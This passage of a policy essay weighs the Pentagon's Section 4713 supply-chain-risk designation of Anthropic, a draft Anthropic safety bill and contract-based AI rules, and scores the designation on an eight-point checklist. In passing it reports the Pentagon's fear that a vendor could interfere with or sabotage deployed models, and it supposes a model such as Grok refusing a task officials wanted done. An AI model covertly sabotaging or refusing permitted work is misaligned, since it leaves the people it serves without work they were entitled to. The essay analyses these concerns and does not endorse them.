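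One test for people who support this power under Trump is whether they would accept it under a president they oppose. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A Democratic president's defense secretary could use that ruling against xAI if Grok refused a task the Pentagon wanted done. Supporters could consistently accept this because voters could remove that president too, but that check would give xAI little protection before the next election.

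Critics of the designation see it as punishment for safety limits. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) relies on Judge Lin's distinction between rejecting a vendor's terms and punishing the vendor for them. The Pentagon's best reply is that merely refusing to buy Claude would leave it inside contractors' systems. Many critics would probably like it if a later administration excluded a developer that refused to let officials test its models for biological dangers and publicly attacked the tests. But by their own argument, that developer should get notice and evidence, and the ban should be narrow.

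Others see contracts as a good way to set safety standards. Nguyen, the former NSA official, approves of NSPM-11 because it makes testing and control part of the contract, so that a system is "severable the moment it goes wrong". He expects that what governments and businesses buy over the next three years will determine which developers operate at scale, and on whose terms. But the next president can use contract conditions for other aims. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* describes candidates of both parties campaigning against data centres in 2026, so a future administration might refuse to buy from developers that build them in towns that oppose them. Supporters could more easily accept a different administration having this power if every condition had to concern the product the agency was buying.

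Nguyen also wants Congress to set limits on surveillance and autonomy, and Anthropic has drafted a bill on dangerous models. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, says the bill would let Commerce seek a court order against a dangerous, poorly safeguarded model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. On June 12, by contrast, Lutnick acted alone and gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes.

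Even people who want regulation objected to the leaked draft. The blogger thezvi considers it too weak to justify overriding state laws (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino answered that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording to preserve more of the states' role. A developer also has an obvious conflict of interest when it drafts the law that would govern it.

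A statute like this would be the easiest of these powers to accept in an opponent's hands, because officials would need both an evaluator and a judge to agree. That protection would still depend on who chose the evaluator and how closely the judge examined the assessment. Congress would also need to allow a temporary emergency order, or a dangerous model could stay on sale while the court prepared for a hearing.

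### A checklist, applied to the Section 4713 designation

An official or reviewer can score a proposed measure on eight criteria, giving 2 for each one it meets, 1 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it does not. The scores below are for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under Section 4713, as it stood in late November 2026.

| Point | Question | The designation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
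| Stated aim | Have officials given one clear reason and kept to it? | They first feared interference with deployed models, then with future ones | 1 |
| Legal fit | Does the statute cover this conduct? | The D.C. Circuit said yes, by two votes to one | 2 |
| Narrowness | Does the measure stop where the risk stops? | It leaves private business alone but covers office software as well as weapons | 1 |
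| Notice | Could the company answer first? | No | 0 |
| Evidence | Do known facts support the reason? | Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, but nobody has shown sabotage | 1 |
| Review | Can an outsider check the decision promptly? | A court did, more than six months later | 1 |
| Expiry | Does it end unless officials renew it? | No, but the statute requires a yearly review | 1 |
| Cost of reversal | Can officials undo it cheaply? | They can lift it at once, but would have to test and reinstall Claude | 1 |

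The total is 8 out of 16, though some scores are debatable. A reader who agrees with Judge Henderson would give 0 for legal fit, lowering the total to 6. A reader who accepts that the case was urgent might give 1 for notice, but the Pentagon kept using Claude for months even though a defense official told Bloomberg that the designation was "effective immediately" (*Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

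The score for the stated aim could also be lower. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". That complaint about contract terms is much closer to Anthropic's account of the dispute than to the fear of hidden changes that the Pentagon described in court.

The Pentagon could improve several scores at its first yearly review, which should be due around March 2027. It could send Anthropic its current reasons for the ban a month beforehand, consider the reply, and limit the ban to systems used in operations. Fortune reported that Hegseth declared in June that the department had removed the company "forever", which makes real reconsideration harder.
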